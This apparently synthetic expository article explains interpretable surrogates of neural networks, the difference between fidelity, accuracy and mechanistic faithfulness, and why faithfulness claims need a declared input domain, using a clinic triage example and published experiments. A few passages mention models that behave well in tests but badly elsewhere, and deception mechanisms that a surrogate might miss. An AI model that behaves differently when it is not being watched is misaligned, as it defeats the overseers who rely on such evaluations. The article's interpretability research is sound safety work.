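# Declared domains and global faithfulness claims for interpretable surrogates of neural networks

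## Surrogates, fidelity and the two ways of stating a match

An interpretable surrogate is a simple model that stands in for a trained neural network, called the original network, so that people can read how the simple model works and draw conclusions about the network. The surrogate may be a list of if-then rules, a small part of the original network, or a copy of it with some layers swapped for more readable ones. Its value depends on the claim that the two match. Some builders make that claim without limiting the inputs, and others make it only for a set of inputs they describe in advance. The choice matters most when somebody wants to use the surrogate as evidence that the network is safe.

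For example, a clinic might use a neural network to sort patients' website messages by urgency, so that nurses open the urgent ones first. Nobody can tell from the network's weights why it ranked a message about a stiff neck as least urgent. So the developers fit a rule list to the network, with rules such as "if the patient has chest pain and is short of breath, the message is urgent", and a doctor reads the rules and objects to any that look dangerous. The developers state that the rule list matches the network on messages from adults that are in English and under 300 words. Later the clinic begins to serve children and speakers of other languages.

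### Why people build a stand-in

The standard reason to extract a readable model from a network, rather than train one directly on the data, is that on many problems the network predicts better (Craven and Shavlik, 1995, *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*). Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, extracts a decision tree (a flowchart of tests that ends in a label) from a trained network. On a set of heart-disease records, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly, and a conventional tree learned from the data classified 71.0% correctly. The TREPAN tree reached 81.8%, keeping most of the network's advantage over the conventional tree.

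Once the surrogate exists, people can reason with it directly instead of querying the network, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes. The doctor can use the rule list to work out what happens to every message that mentions a fever, which she would otherwise have to investigate by trying messages on the network one at a time.

Safety researchers also want to detect models that behave well in tests but badly elsewhere. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that behavioural tests are weak against such models, and that examining the internal computation might catch what the tests miss. They concede that the step from understanding a model to making it safer is largely untested.

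### Three kinds of surrogate

To fit a rule list or tree, developers run the network on many inputs, record its outputs, and train the readable model on those outputs instead of the true labels. TREPAN can also make up new inputs and ask the network to label them, which helps deep in the tree, where few real examples remain. It first grows the branches where many inputs arrive and the tree often disagrees with the network. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to language models fine-tuned to classify text. It translates the classifier's internal states into vocabulary words, picks up to 16 of them as yes-or-no variables, and fits a rule to the classifier's predictions. With 16 variables, the rules agreed with the classifier on 88.8% of test inputs, averaged over six two-class tasks. Agreement was 98.3% for SMS spam and 75.0% for sarcasm.

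A circuit is a subset of the network's components that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour. The working definition in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) is a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. To run a circuit as a stand-in for the network, researchers must decide how to handle the components outside it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) fixes each of these at its average activation over a dataset while the circuit computes as usual. It then scores the circuit on a scale where 0 is the performance with every component fixed at its average and 1 is the performance of the whole model. Because the score compares averages over the dataset, a circuit that overshoots on some inputs and undershoots on others can still score near 1. Barez and colleagues add that components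 left out of a circuit may be the ones that handle edge cases.

A replacement model keeps the network's overall layout but swaps some of its layers, usually the MLP layers of a language model. In these blocks of neurons, a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a transcoder for such a layer. A transcoder is a much wider layer that receives the same input and learns to produce the same output, under a penalty that keeps most of its units inactive at any moment. The few active units, called features, are often easy to interpret. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a replacement model for an 18-layer language model from cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers as well as their own. The largest version produced the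 same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because the team kept only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is the measured agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the network's on given inputs. For a classifier *f* and a surrogate *g*, the usual measure is the probability that *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) when *x* comes from a named distribution. Developers estimate this as the share of test inputs that both models label the same way. For numerical outputs they often use R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

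The number also depends on which outputs one compares. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons of a layer and added a small trained correction. This reduced layer reproduced the original layer's output less well than a transcoder did, but substituting it into the model changed the next-token probabilities less than substituting the transcoder did. A transcoder can thus capture detail in a layer's output that makes no difference to the model's final output.

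Accuracy is agreement with the truth, which is separate from fidelity. Suppose the clinic's network has only two labels, urgent and routine, and labels 90% of messages correctly, and the rule list agrees with it on 95%. Each disagreement makes either a correct label wrong or a wrong label correct, so the rule list's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would reproduce all of the network's mistakes, which is desirable in a safety review. J-Miner's rules reproduce mistakes less reliably than their average fidelity suggests. Gao and colleagues collected 281 test inputs that the classifiers got wrong, and the rules matched the classifier on only 66.2% of them. A reviewer who reads the rules to find the classifier's errors will miss about a third of them.

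The confusion runs in the other direction too, when people take high fidelity as a sign that the surrogate has captured what the network is good at. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested this by fitting a linear surrogate to a network's predictions and, for comparison, an ordinary linear model to the data. On a dataset of medical insurance costs the surrogate reached a fidelity of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the scores came out differently:

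| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate accounts for 92% of the variation in the network's output, but it predicts costs worse than a model anyone could have fitted without the network. The network's advantage over that model lies in the 8% that the surrogate leaves out.

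This is partly expected, because the ordinary linear model is by construction the best linear fit to the costs in its training sample. No linear surrogate can beat it there, however high its fidelity. The further drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same sample, the gap between them would equal the linear part of the network's own error. That part would make up about 0.11 of the 0.13 that the network left unexplained, which is strange for a trained network because a linear correction could remove it. Eshbaugh gives single values with no error range, so the exact size of the drop deserves little weight, but the distinction itself does not depend on it.

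A second case in the same paper uses California house prices. Fidelity was about 0.65 both for homes in the middle 80% of the income range, which the network was trained on, and for homes in the top 10%. But the surrogate's prediction error was clearly larger than the network's in the middle range and smaller in the top range.

### Fidelity and mechanism

Mechanistic faithfulness is a stronger property than fidelity: the surrogate reaches its outputs by the same internal computation as the network. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which put a list in the same order by different steps. (The vocabulary in this field is loose, and many papers write "faithfulness" for plain agreement of outputs.)

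Olah's note, which he offers as preliminary, describes a model that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each, using two units per number, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns this solution. Olah then made one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, recur in the training data. The transcoder developed a unit that fires on that input and produces the whole answer at once, because the penalty on active units is lower for one unit than for three. Nothing in the original model corresponds to that unit, so a reader of the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the model had memorised an example.

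*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports a related failure in a small logic network whose true circuit the researchers knew. Their transcoder turned a computation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the outputs still matched. In the J-Miner experiments, Gao and colleagues trained a small text reader to supply the rule's 16 variables, so that the rule could run without the classifier. When they also trained the reader to match the classifier's verdicts, fidelity rose from 91.1% to 93.3%, but the reader's score for recovering the classifier's internal variables fell from 0.686 to 0.655.

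Researchers who want evidence about mechanism therefore have to intervene. Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in a version of their replacement model, made the corresponding change in the original model, and compared the downstream effects. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded over more layers.

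The difference matters for safety work. If researchers search a replacement model for a mechanism of deception and find none, their finding is about the replacement, and Barez and colleagues point out that the original may still contain one. Someone who knew that the rule list and the clinic's network ran the same computation could also infer that they agree on untested messages. Agreement on a test set doesn't support that inference, because two different computations can give the same outputs on the test set and different outputs elsewhere.

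### Global and scoped claims

In the clinic's case, a global claim is "the rule list matches the network". A scoped claim is "on messages from adults, in English, under 300 words, the rule list matches the network". The set of inputs named in the scoped claim is its declared domain. Both claims are still imprecise, because "matches" could mean agreement on most messages or on every one, and for numerical outputs it needs a tolerance.

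People want global claims because they study a model to learn what it does in general, and a result tied to a few inputs doesn't show that. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. That input alone doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature always does.

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), however, describe in *Understanding surrogate explanations* a trade-off between a surrogate's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, meaning how much of the input space it has to serve. When they reduced coverage, it became easier to find a simple surrogate with high fidelity. The extreme case is what Ameisen and colleagues call a local replacement model, which covers a single prompt. They add back the transcoders' errors and freeze the parts that move information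 between words, so that the model's outputs on that prompt match the original's exactly. A match on one prompt isn't enough for a clinic that receives new messages every day. A workable domain has to be wide enough to cover the job and narrow enough for the match to hold.

Every fidelity figure is measured on some set of inputs, whether or not the builder mentions it. Gao and colleagues define fidelity over a named distribution and call their rules "distribution-bounded approximations". *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises builders to report the region a local surrogate covers and to flag the regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. A builder who measures agreement on one set of inputs but reports it without naming that set claims more than the measurement supports.

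The omission starts to matter under distribution shift, when the inputs or their frequencies change between testing and deployment. With the clinic's new patients, for example, messages about infants and messages in Portuguese now arrive daily, though there were none before. Fidelity can drop badly after such a change, as it did for Eshbaugh's surrogate on the homes with the lowest incomes.

The difference between the global and scoped claims matters most inside a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks. The clinic might argue that the rules never mark a message about chest pain as routine, that the network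 matches the rules, and that the network therefore never marks such a message as routine. The second step is the claim of match. If a mother writes in Portuguese that her two-year-old has pain in his chest, an argument that uses the global claim covers her message, although nobody has compared the rules and the network on anything like it. An argument that uses the scoped claim does not cover it, so the clinic needs some other reason to trust the network with her message.

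## Writing the claim so that it can be checked

The clinic's scoped claim specifies its inputs but doesn't define "matches". If a nurse finds one message in ten thousand that the rule list and the network label differently, she can't tell whether she has refuted the claim. The developers have to settle six things before they test.

| What to state | In the clinic's case |
|---|---|
| The inputs | Messages from adults, in English, under 300 words |
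| Average or worst case | Average: at most 0.1% disagreement on messages as they arrived from March to May |
| The measure of difference | Whether the two models give a message different labels |
| The tolerance | Zero: any difference in label counts as disagreement |
| The confidence | 95%, because the developers estimate the rate from a sample |
| Outputs only, or internal interventions too | Labels only |

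The rate describes messages and is easy to mix up with the confidence, which describes how far to trust the estimate of the rate. The confidence depends on how many messages the developers test. If the network gave each message an urgency score from 0 to 100 instead of a label, the tolerance might be 5 points.

The choice of measure can decide whether a surrogate passes. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), compared three published circuits with the small language models they came from, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give every possible next word the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. One circuit handles sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 41. Its worst divergence was 5.31, but in its ten worst cases the circuit and the full model had the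 same most likely answer. On those cases, the circuit passes if the claim is about the most likely answer and fails if the claim is about probabilities with a KL tolerance of 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports both kinds of measure for each circuit, so readers can see where the results differ.

For circuits, the measure also includes the method of switching off the rest of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2, the indirect-object circuit, which completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the right name. Its discoverers had reported that it recovers 87% of the network's preference for the right name over the wrong one. With other reasonable ways of switching off the remaining components, the score could exceed 100% or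 fall below 0%. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave a substantially higher score than averaging before taking the percentage. To repeat the test, a reader needs to know the switching-off method and the order of averaging as well as the 87% figure.

### The claims as formulas

As before, *f*(*x*) is the network's output on an input *x*, and *g*(*x*) is the surrogate's. Let *d* measure the difference between two outputs, and let *δ* be the tolerance. If the outputs are labels, *d* is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ, and *δ* is 0.

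| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| Global | *d*(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) ≤ *δ* for every *x* in *X* |
| Scoped, worst-case | *d*(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) ≤ *δ* for every *x* in *D* |
| Scoped, average | Pr[*d*(*f*(*x*), *g*(*x*)) > *δ*] ≤ *e* when *x* comes from *P* |

*X* is the set of all inputs the network accepts, which for the clinic's network is any text, including recipes and random characters. *D* is the declared domain. *P* is a named distribution over inputs in *D*, meaning a list of which inputs occur and how often. Pr stands for probability, and *e* is the highest rate of disagreement the claim allows.

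Taken literally, a claim of global faithfulness is a worst-case claim over all possible inputs, and few builders have evidence for that. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes surrogates that aim to reproduce the network exactly over all or part of the input space, but notes that most common surrogates only have to agree with the network on a finite set of instances. An average-case version of the global claim would need a distribution over all possible inputs, which somebody has to choose.

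Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) write out a worst-case claim in full in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their surrogates are circuits in small image classifiers. The domain is a list of images plus every image within a small fixed distance of one of them, and the circuit's output scores must stay within *δ* of the network's throughout the domain. They also state the values at which they hold the components outside the circuit. When they built circuits by checking agreement only on sampled images, which left the other images in the surrounding region untested, the match held throughout that region for between 9.5% and 46.5% of circuits, depending on the dataset.

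A claim about percentiles is a version of the average claim. For the indirect-object circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso measured an average divergence of 5.15, a 99th percentile of 9.25 and a maximum of 14.64 over a million test pairs. Each pair consists of an input and a second input that supplies the values for the components outside the circuit. "The divergence is at most 9.25 on 99% of pairs" fits the average formula with *δ* = 9.25 and *e* = 1%, which is a generous tolerance. The maximum of 14.64 doesn't establish a worst-case claim, since an untested pair could be worse. Many of the worst pairs involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The dataset contained only eight objects, and the paper suggests that the circuit might do very badly on others.

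### Percentages without a distribution

Suppose the developers announce that "the surrogate is 99.9% faithful". This is an average claim with *e* = 0.1% and no stated *P*. It can't be a worst-case claim, because a worst-case claim must hold for every input it covers, not just 99.9% of them. It is a scoped claim with an undeclared domain, even though it sounds global.

Without *P*, the reader can't judge how hard the test was, either. If the network labels 99.9% of test messages as routine, a rule list that labels every message as routine is 99.9% faithful, even though it misses every message that the network labels as urgent.

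Published scores often depend on the dataset used to compute them. Eshbaugh calls his fidelity score "a single, global measure" of how well a linear model can imitate a network. He uses "global" in a normal sense, to distinguish the score from explanations of single predictions, but he computes it on particular datasets, and it changes when the data do. The circuit score in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also depends on the dataset.

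In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) collected 186 claims about the insides of models from 50 papers. In roughly half, the wording could suggest stronger causal evidence than the method provides, as when a paper calls a set of components "the circuit" after showing only that it is one sufficient set. A language model did the main annotation under human oversight. When seven models repeated it with fixed instructions, the share ranged from 34% to 66%, so "half" is a rough estimate. Joshi and colleagues also list generalising from a single distribution as a common pattern of overclaiming, but their score compares kinds of causal evidence, so it doesn't measure how many claims have an undeclared domain.

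Their remedy is a one-page checklist for authors. Its last entry is "This applies to: (and not beyond)", and the sample answer limits the claim to English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, excluding other languages, larger models and different tasks. The checklist has no entry for the tolerance, or for whether the claim concerns the average or the worst case, so a builder could complete it and still leave the nurse unsure what one disagreement means.

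### When the mix of inputs changes

The two scoped forms differ most when the inputs stay inside the domain but some become more common. A worst-case claim that the outputs differ by at most *δ* on every input in *D* is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how often each input occurs.

An average claim can weaken, and there is a limit on how much. Write *p*(*x*) for the frequency of an input in testing and *q*(*x*) for its frequency in deployment. Let *b*(*x*) be 1 if the two models disagree on *x* and 0 if they agree, and let *w* be the largest value of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) over all inputs. Then

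deployment disagreement = Σ *q*(*x*) *b*(*x*) = Σ [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] *p*(*x*) *b*(*x*) ≤ *w* Σ *p*(*x*) *b*(*x*) ≤ *w* × *e*.

The second step multiplies and divides by *p*(*x*). The third replaces each ratio with the largest one. The remaining factor is the disagreement rate in testing, which is at most *e*. The result is the limiting case of a lemma that Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) proved in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* for models trained on one distribution and used on another.

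Suppose the clinic tests 10,000 messages, and 100 of them are about pregnancy. The rule list and the network disagree on 10 of those 100 and on none of the others, so average disagreement is 0.1%. Then the clinic opens a maternity service, and pregnancy messages grow from 1% of the total to 30%. Every new message is still written by an adult, in English, and under 300 words long. Of the next 10,000 messages, about 3,000 are about pregnancy, and the models disagree on about 300 of those, so average disagreement rises to 3%. The largest ratio of new to old share is 30%/1% = 30, so the bound is 30 × 0.1% = 3%, which matches the new disagreement.

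The bound is exact here because every disagreement lies in the group that grew. If the disagreements had been spread evenly over all messages, the rate would have stayed at 0.1%. Mansour and colleagues use the same idea to prove that their bounds are almost tight, constructing a new distribution that makes every input in the disagreement set more common by the same factor. So a builder who knows only *e* and *w* can't promise a rate below *w* × *e*.

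The hard part is knowing *w*. By a lemma in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020), the ratio stays below a given number for essentially all inputs exactly when no subgroup's share grows by more than that factor, including subgroups nobody has thought of. In the example, *w* is 30 only if the mix of pregnancy messages stays the same. Suppose the 10 disagreements were all on messages about a baby moving less than usual, and the models disagree on every such message. If these messages become a fifth of the pregnancy messages, their share of all messages grows from 0.1% to 6%, so *w* is 60 and disagreement is 6%. A manager who watched only the share of pregnancy messages would have expected at most 3%.

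Test data can't supply *w*, because it depends on messages that haven't arrived, so it has to be assumed. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes upper and lower limits on the ratio as common in sensitivity analysis. The developers could write the assumption into the claim: "at most 0.1% disagreement on the spring messages, and at most 3% as long as no group of messages becomes more than thirty times as common". This is still an average claim, but it covers a stated amount of change. It doesn't cover inputs with a test frequency of zero, where the ratio is infinite. These include all inputs outside the domain and any inside it that *P* leaves out.

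One rare group can also make the bound useless. If messages about a recalled drug go from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, *w* is 1,000 and the bound is 100%. The full lemma by Mansour and colleagues includes versions that depend less on the single largest ratio. One multiplies the average ratio over deployment inputs by *e* and takes the square root. Here the average ratio is about 11, which gives a bound of 10.5%. For the maternity service, this version gives 9.7%, which is worse than the simple bound. A clinic that knows which group has grown can get a tighter bound by counting that group separately. Even if the models disagree on every recall message, that adds 1 percentage point, so the total is at most about 1.1%.

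The bound does not apply to scores in which errors can cancel. Suppose a circuit recovers 150% of the network's preference on half the prompts and 50% on the other half, and the network's preference is equally strong on all of them. The average is 100%. If the first half grows to three quarters of the prompts, the score moves to 125%, even though *w* is only 1.5 and the apparent error was zero. Something similar could also happen with the indirect-object circuit. Miller and colleagues found that it matched the network on average but not on many individual prompts, and that it scored consistently higher when the two names came in one order than in the other. To use the bound, a builder needs a measure that counts each input's disagreement separately and never below zero.

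### Claims about internal interventions

The last row of the clinic's table limits the claim to labels. A builder who wants to claim mechanistic faithfulness has to state which changes inside the network the surrogate should predict, and how often each one counts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) provides a general form for such a statement. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning experiment that found "significant" activity in a dead salmon because the researchers hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons.

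In this framework an explanation is a surrogate that answers causal queries about the network. A query can be a plain question about outputs, or it can be a question about an intervention, such as "what would the network output if we forced this neuron to 1?" The builder declares a distribution of queries, called *μ*, along with a class of admissible surrogates and a measure of difference between answers. The surrogate's risk is its average error:

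*L*(*g*) = average of *d*(network's answer to *q*, surrogate's answer to *q*), when the query *q* comes from *μ*.

The builder now declares two distributions, one over inputs and one over queries. A claim about inputs alone is the special case in which every query is about the network's normal output. The usual circuit score also fits this form, with queries about what happens when everything outside the circuit is switched off. Interchange-intervention accuracy fits too. In that test, researchers copy an internal value from one input's run into another's and check whether the surrogate predicts the result.

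The paper uses a very small network to show why the second one matters. The input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. There are three circuits to compare: A alone, B alone, and both together, with any unit outside the circuit set to 0. All three give the right output on every possible input, so even a global worst-case claim about outputs is true of each. But if A is forced to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1 and the B-only circuit outputs 0. Only the circuit with both units matches the network under every such intervention. An engineer who believed the B-only circuit might disable B to stop the network from ever outputting 1, but because of A, the network would still output 1 whenever the input was 1.

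A preference for simple explanations can't decide between the smallest perfect circuits, A alone and B alone, because they are mirror images. Adding queries helps. As long as some surrogate answers every query exactly, a new query can only remove candidates from the set of perfect surrogates, and dropping a query can only add them. The same reasoning applies to inputs, so a narrow domain leaves more surrogates that match equally well and may describe different mechanisms.

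Because the risk *L* is an average, a surrogate can score well by predicting the common interventions and still fail on the one that a safety team cares about. Other work also considers the worst case. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which measures how well a simple causal model stands in for a detailed one, first defines the distance between the two by the intervention on which they differ most. It then adds a version based on expected distance, for cases where people know roughly how likely the different detailed interventions are. Hadad and colleagues let the components outside a circuit take any values that they reach on some input in the domain, and require the circuit's output to stay within tolerance for all of them. Of the circuits found by fixing those components at zero or at their average, between 33% and 63% met this standard, depending on the dataset and method.

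*The Dead Salmons* also asks builders to run their method on a network that can't contain the mechanism, such as a copy with random weights. In one of its experiments, simple classifiers were trained to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers beat random guessing at every layer. But a statistical test could not distinguish them, at any layer, from classifiers trained on 100 randomly reset copies of BERT. A builder who reported only the comparison with guessing would have credited the trained network with a result that random weights also produce.

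The framework lets a builder choose queries that favour a particular surrogate, but requires the builder to report the choice so that readers can treat it as an assumption. Choosing well is also hard, because in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate one pathway from its backups. The clinic's developers avoid this problem by claiming "labels only". They can't claim more, because their rule list has no parts that correspond to parts of the network, so they have no internal interventions to compare.

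## Testing the claim that a surrogate matches everywhere

Before the clinic starts treating children, the doctor wants to know how the network will handle messages about them. The scoped claim doesn't help her, because it covers only adults. If the rule list matched the network on every input, she could find out by reading the rules. She might see that a message about a feverish baby who won't feed meets none of the urgent rules, and ask the developers to fix the network before any such message arrived.

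Predictions like this are the main reason to aim for a global claim. People who simplify a network hope to predict how it will behave in unfamiliar situations and anticipate its failures, as Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues explain in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024). Safety teams need such predictions even more than the clinic does, because a claim limited to tested kinds of input can't help them catch a model that misbehaves only on other kinds.

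The hope that a surrogate will match a network everywhere rests on the surrogate capturing the network's mechanism. An engineer who knows how a pocket calculator adds can predict its answer to a sum that nobody has typed in, and that it will fail on numbers too long for the display. A mechanistically faithful surrogate should allow the same kind of prediction. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a test of this. If an interpretation has found a real mechanism, it should still predict behaviour after a controlled change of inputs that preserves the mechanism but breaks the shortcuts that could have produced the same answers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) agrees that full understanding may make such predictions possible, but adds that current methods still have trouble detecting failures on new kinds of input.

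### Exact copies that nobody can read

Some surrogates match the network everywhere. Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output zero when their weighted input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. Once you know which neurons are on and which are off, the rest of the calculation is multiplication by fixed numbers and addition. You can therefore rewrite the network as a decision tree that gives the same output on every possible input. Each level of the tree tests whether one neuron is on, and each leaf holds the formula for that combination of on and off neurons.

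Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, did this for a tiny network that he had trained to square numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. It has four neurons that can switch (a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of zeroing them), so the full tree has 2⁴ = 16 leaves. Most of these are impossible to reach, since a number below −1.16 can't also be above 0.32. Five remain:

| Input *x* | Network's output |
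|---|---|
| Below −1.16 | −3.67*x* − 3.22 |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00*x* − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37*x* − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55*x* + 0.09 |
| Above 1 | 3.47*x* − 2.83 |

For an input of 10, far outside the training range, the last row gives about 32, but the right answer is 100. For −10, the first row gives about 33, so the network hasn't learned that squaring is symmetrical either. Anyone with this table can predict both failures without running the network, which is what the doctor wanted from her rule list.

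The tree grows very fast. Aytekin points out that 64 neurons in the first layer give at least 2⁶⁴ branches before pruning, or about 18 quintillion. The growth is slower for networks with few inputs. With two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line across a plane, and 64 lines cut a plane into at most 2,081 regions. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) uses a bound on the number of such regions to prove that the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the layers if the number of inputs, outputs and hidden layers stays fixed. This is useful for controllers with a handful of sensor inputs. Networks that process text or images have hundreds or thousands of inputs, so 64 neurons can produce all 2⁶⁴ combinations of on and off.

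Even a small tree of this kind is hard to read because each question compares a weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. A single question in the clinic's tree might involve thousands of words. In *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) call the resulting trees "too complex to understand" and summarise them by how much each input matters. Their method saves memory by building only the branches that some input in the dataset reaches. They extrapolate that it would still need 31 to 630 gigabytes for a network with 10,000 hidden neurons.

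This shortcut also means that the tree no longer matches the network everywhere. The trimmed tree reproduces the network exactly on the data used to trim it, but a new input can activate a combination of neurons that never occurred in that data. The tree has no branch for such an input, so the software has to go back to the original network. Monke and colleagues could instead remove only the impossible branches, which would keep the match exact everywhere but take much more memory and time. The practical version is therefore exact only on a limited domain, though it has the advantage that the tree gives no answer outside that domain rather than a wrong one.

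### Nested brackets

A surrogate that people can read has to leave something out, and the omitted part may matter only on new inputs. Friedman and colleagues tested this on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained small transformers on 200,000 strings of nested brackets such as `{ ( ) [ ] }`, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still open. For example, after `{ ( ) [` only the square bracket can close.

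The network has two layers. The first appears to compute how deeply nested each position is, and the second uses that depth to find the right opening bracket through attention. Each position has a query, a list of 32 numbers, and every position up to that point has a key of the same length. The position takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match its query.

To build a surrogate, the researchers collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which they varied most. They kept only the first few directions in the second layer and left the rest of the network unchanged. They compared the surrogate's predictions with the original network's on several sets of 20,000 strings. They measured the original network's accuracy on closing brackets at least ten positions after their matching opening brackets.

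| Test set | What it contains | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | Patterns of opening and closing that occur in training, with different bracket types | Perfect |
| New structures | Patterns that don't occur in training, split into strings of up to 32 symbols and longer ones | Nearly perfect |
| Deeper nesting | Strings from a language that allows 20 levels | About 75% |

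With only four of the 32 dimensions, the surrogate matched the network's predictions on nearly 100% of the familiar structures. On new structures the network was still almost always right, but the surrogate often disagreed with it.

The error patterns suggest why the surrogate did worse on unfamiliar strings. The strongest directions mostly record a position's depth coarsely, including whether it is odd or even. A closing bracket and its partner have the same depth, so this information rules out many wrong candidates, which was enough on the familiar strings. On the unfamiliar ones, the surrogate tended to pick an earlier bracket that was an even number of positions away from the right one. Even with eight dimensions, it did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the network often succeeded. The network seems to use additional directions for the deeper levels, which the surrogate misses when it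 is fitted only to shallow strings. A similar loss may be one reason transcoders do worse when their inputs change.

The four-dimensional surrogate failed on ordinary new samples from the training distribution. Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings from that distribution, and the results were nearly identical to those on the long strings with new structures. Almost all the fresh strings also had new structures, because fifteen pairs of brackets can form about 9.7 million patterns and a random string almost never repeats one from training. The familiar set was unusual because it contained only repeated patterns and its longest string had 30 symbols. A builder who tested on that set instead of on fresh samples would have missed the problem and declared a domain far too wide.

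The deeper strings are a real departure from training, and a different surrogate failed on them in the opposite direction. The researchers built this "one-hot" surrogate without fitting anything to data, by changing the second layer so that each position put all its attention on the single best-fitting key. It matched the network well on both familiar and new structures, but on deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the network. The network often gave most of its attention to the right bracket but too much to the others, a mistake the surrogate avoided.

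For a safety review, a surrogate that outperforms the network on new inputs is a bigger problem than one that underperforms it, because it hides real failures. A surrogate that underperforms makes the network look less capable than it is, and the reviewer may waste time on a problem that doesn't exist. The evidence for a global claim would also have looked good, since the surrogate had matched the network on short and long strings with patterns the network had never seen.

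### Computer code

The same team then tried larger models on a more practical task, predicting the next character in a computer program. They trained four-layer transformers on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. Each layer had four attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms with their own keys and queries. The researchers simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters the original model got right.

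Agreement was higher on unseen Java functions than on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go, across three training runs and every level of simplification. The drop was small for spaces and characters in Java keywords, which a model can often guess from the neighbouring text, and larger for closing brackets and names that had already appeared in the function. In the worst case, with one head reduced from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated names was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in another language. This head seems to find an earlier occurrence of the same text and copy what came next.

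A surrogate's builder is unlikely to claim a match at 75%, so that case matters more for the explanation than for the claim. Programs in an unfamiliar language still reuse variable names, which the model has to copy exactly. This copying seems to depend on details in the keys and queries that matter less in Java.

Only some changes of input caused a drop. On Java functions with deeper nesting than in training, Friedman and colleagues found no clear difference, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. They also trained models to translate commands such as "turn thrice" into sequences of actions. The surrogates matched these models as well as before on commands that used a verb in combinations absent from training, but slightly and consistently less well on commands that required longer sequences.

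A surrogate can keep matching the network well beyond the inputs used to build it, but high fidelity on those inputs isn't a reliable sign that it will. The bracket and code experiments gave conflicting results on whether deeper nesting is a problem. The models were small, and a surrogate may match more easily when its builder simplifies one component at a time rather than a whole circuit. Fitting the surrogate to more varied data might close some of the gaps, but not necessarily all of them, because a network can rely on a feature that varies very little across inputs, and a method that keeps the directions with the most variation will drop it.

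### A good fit by a different mechanism

The bracket surrogates are cut-down copies of the network. A transcoder is a new layer with its own weights, so it can also produce the right output through a different computation. Olah's absolute-value example of this is small enough to follow in detail.

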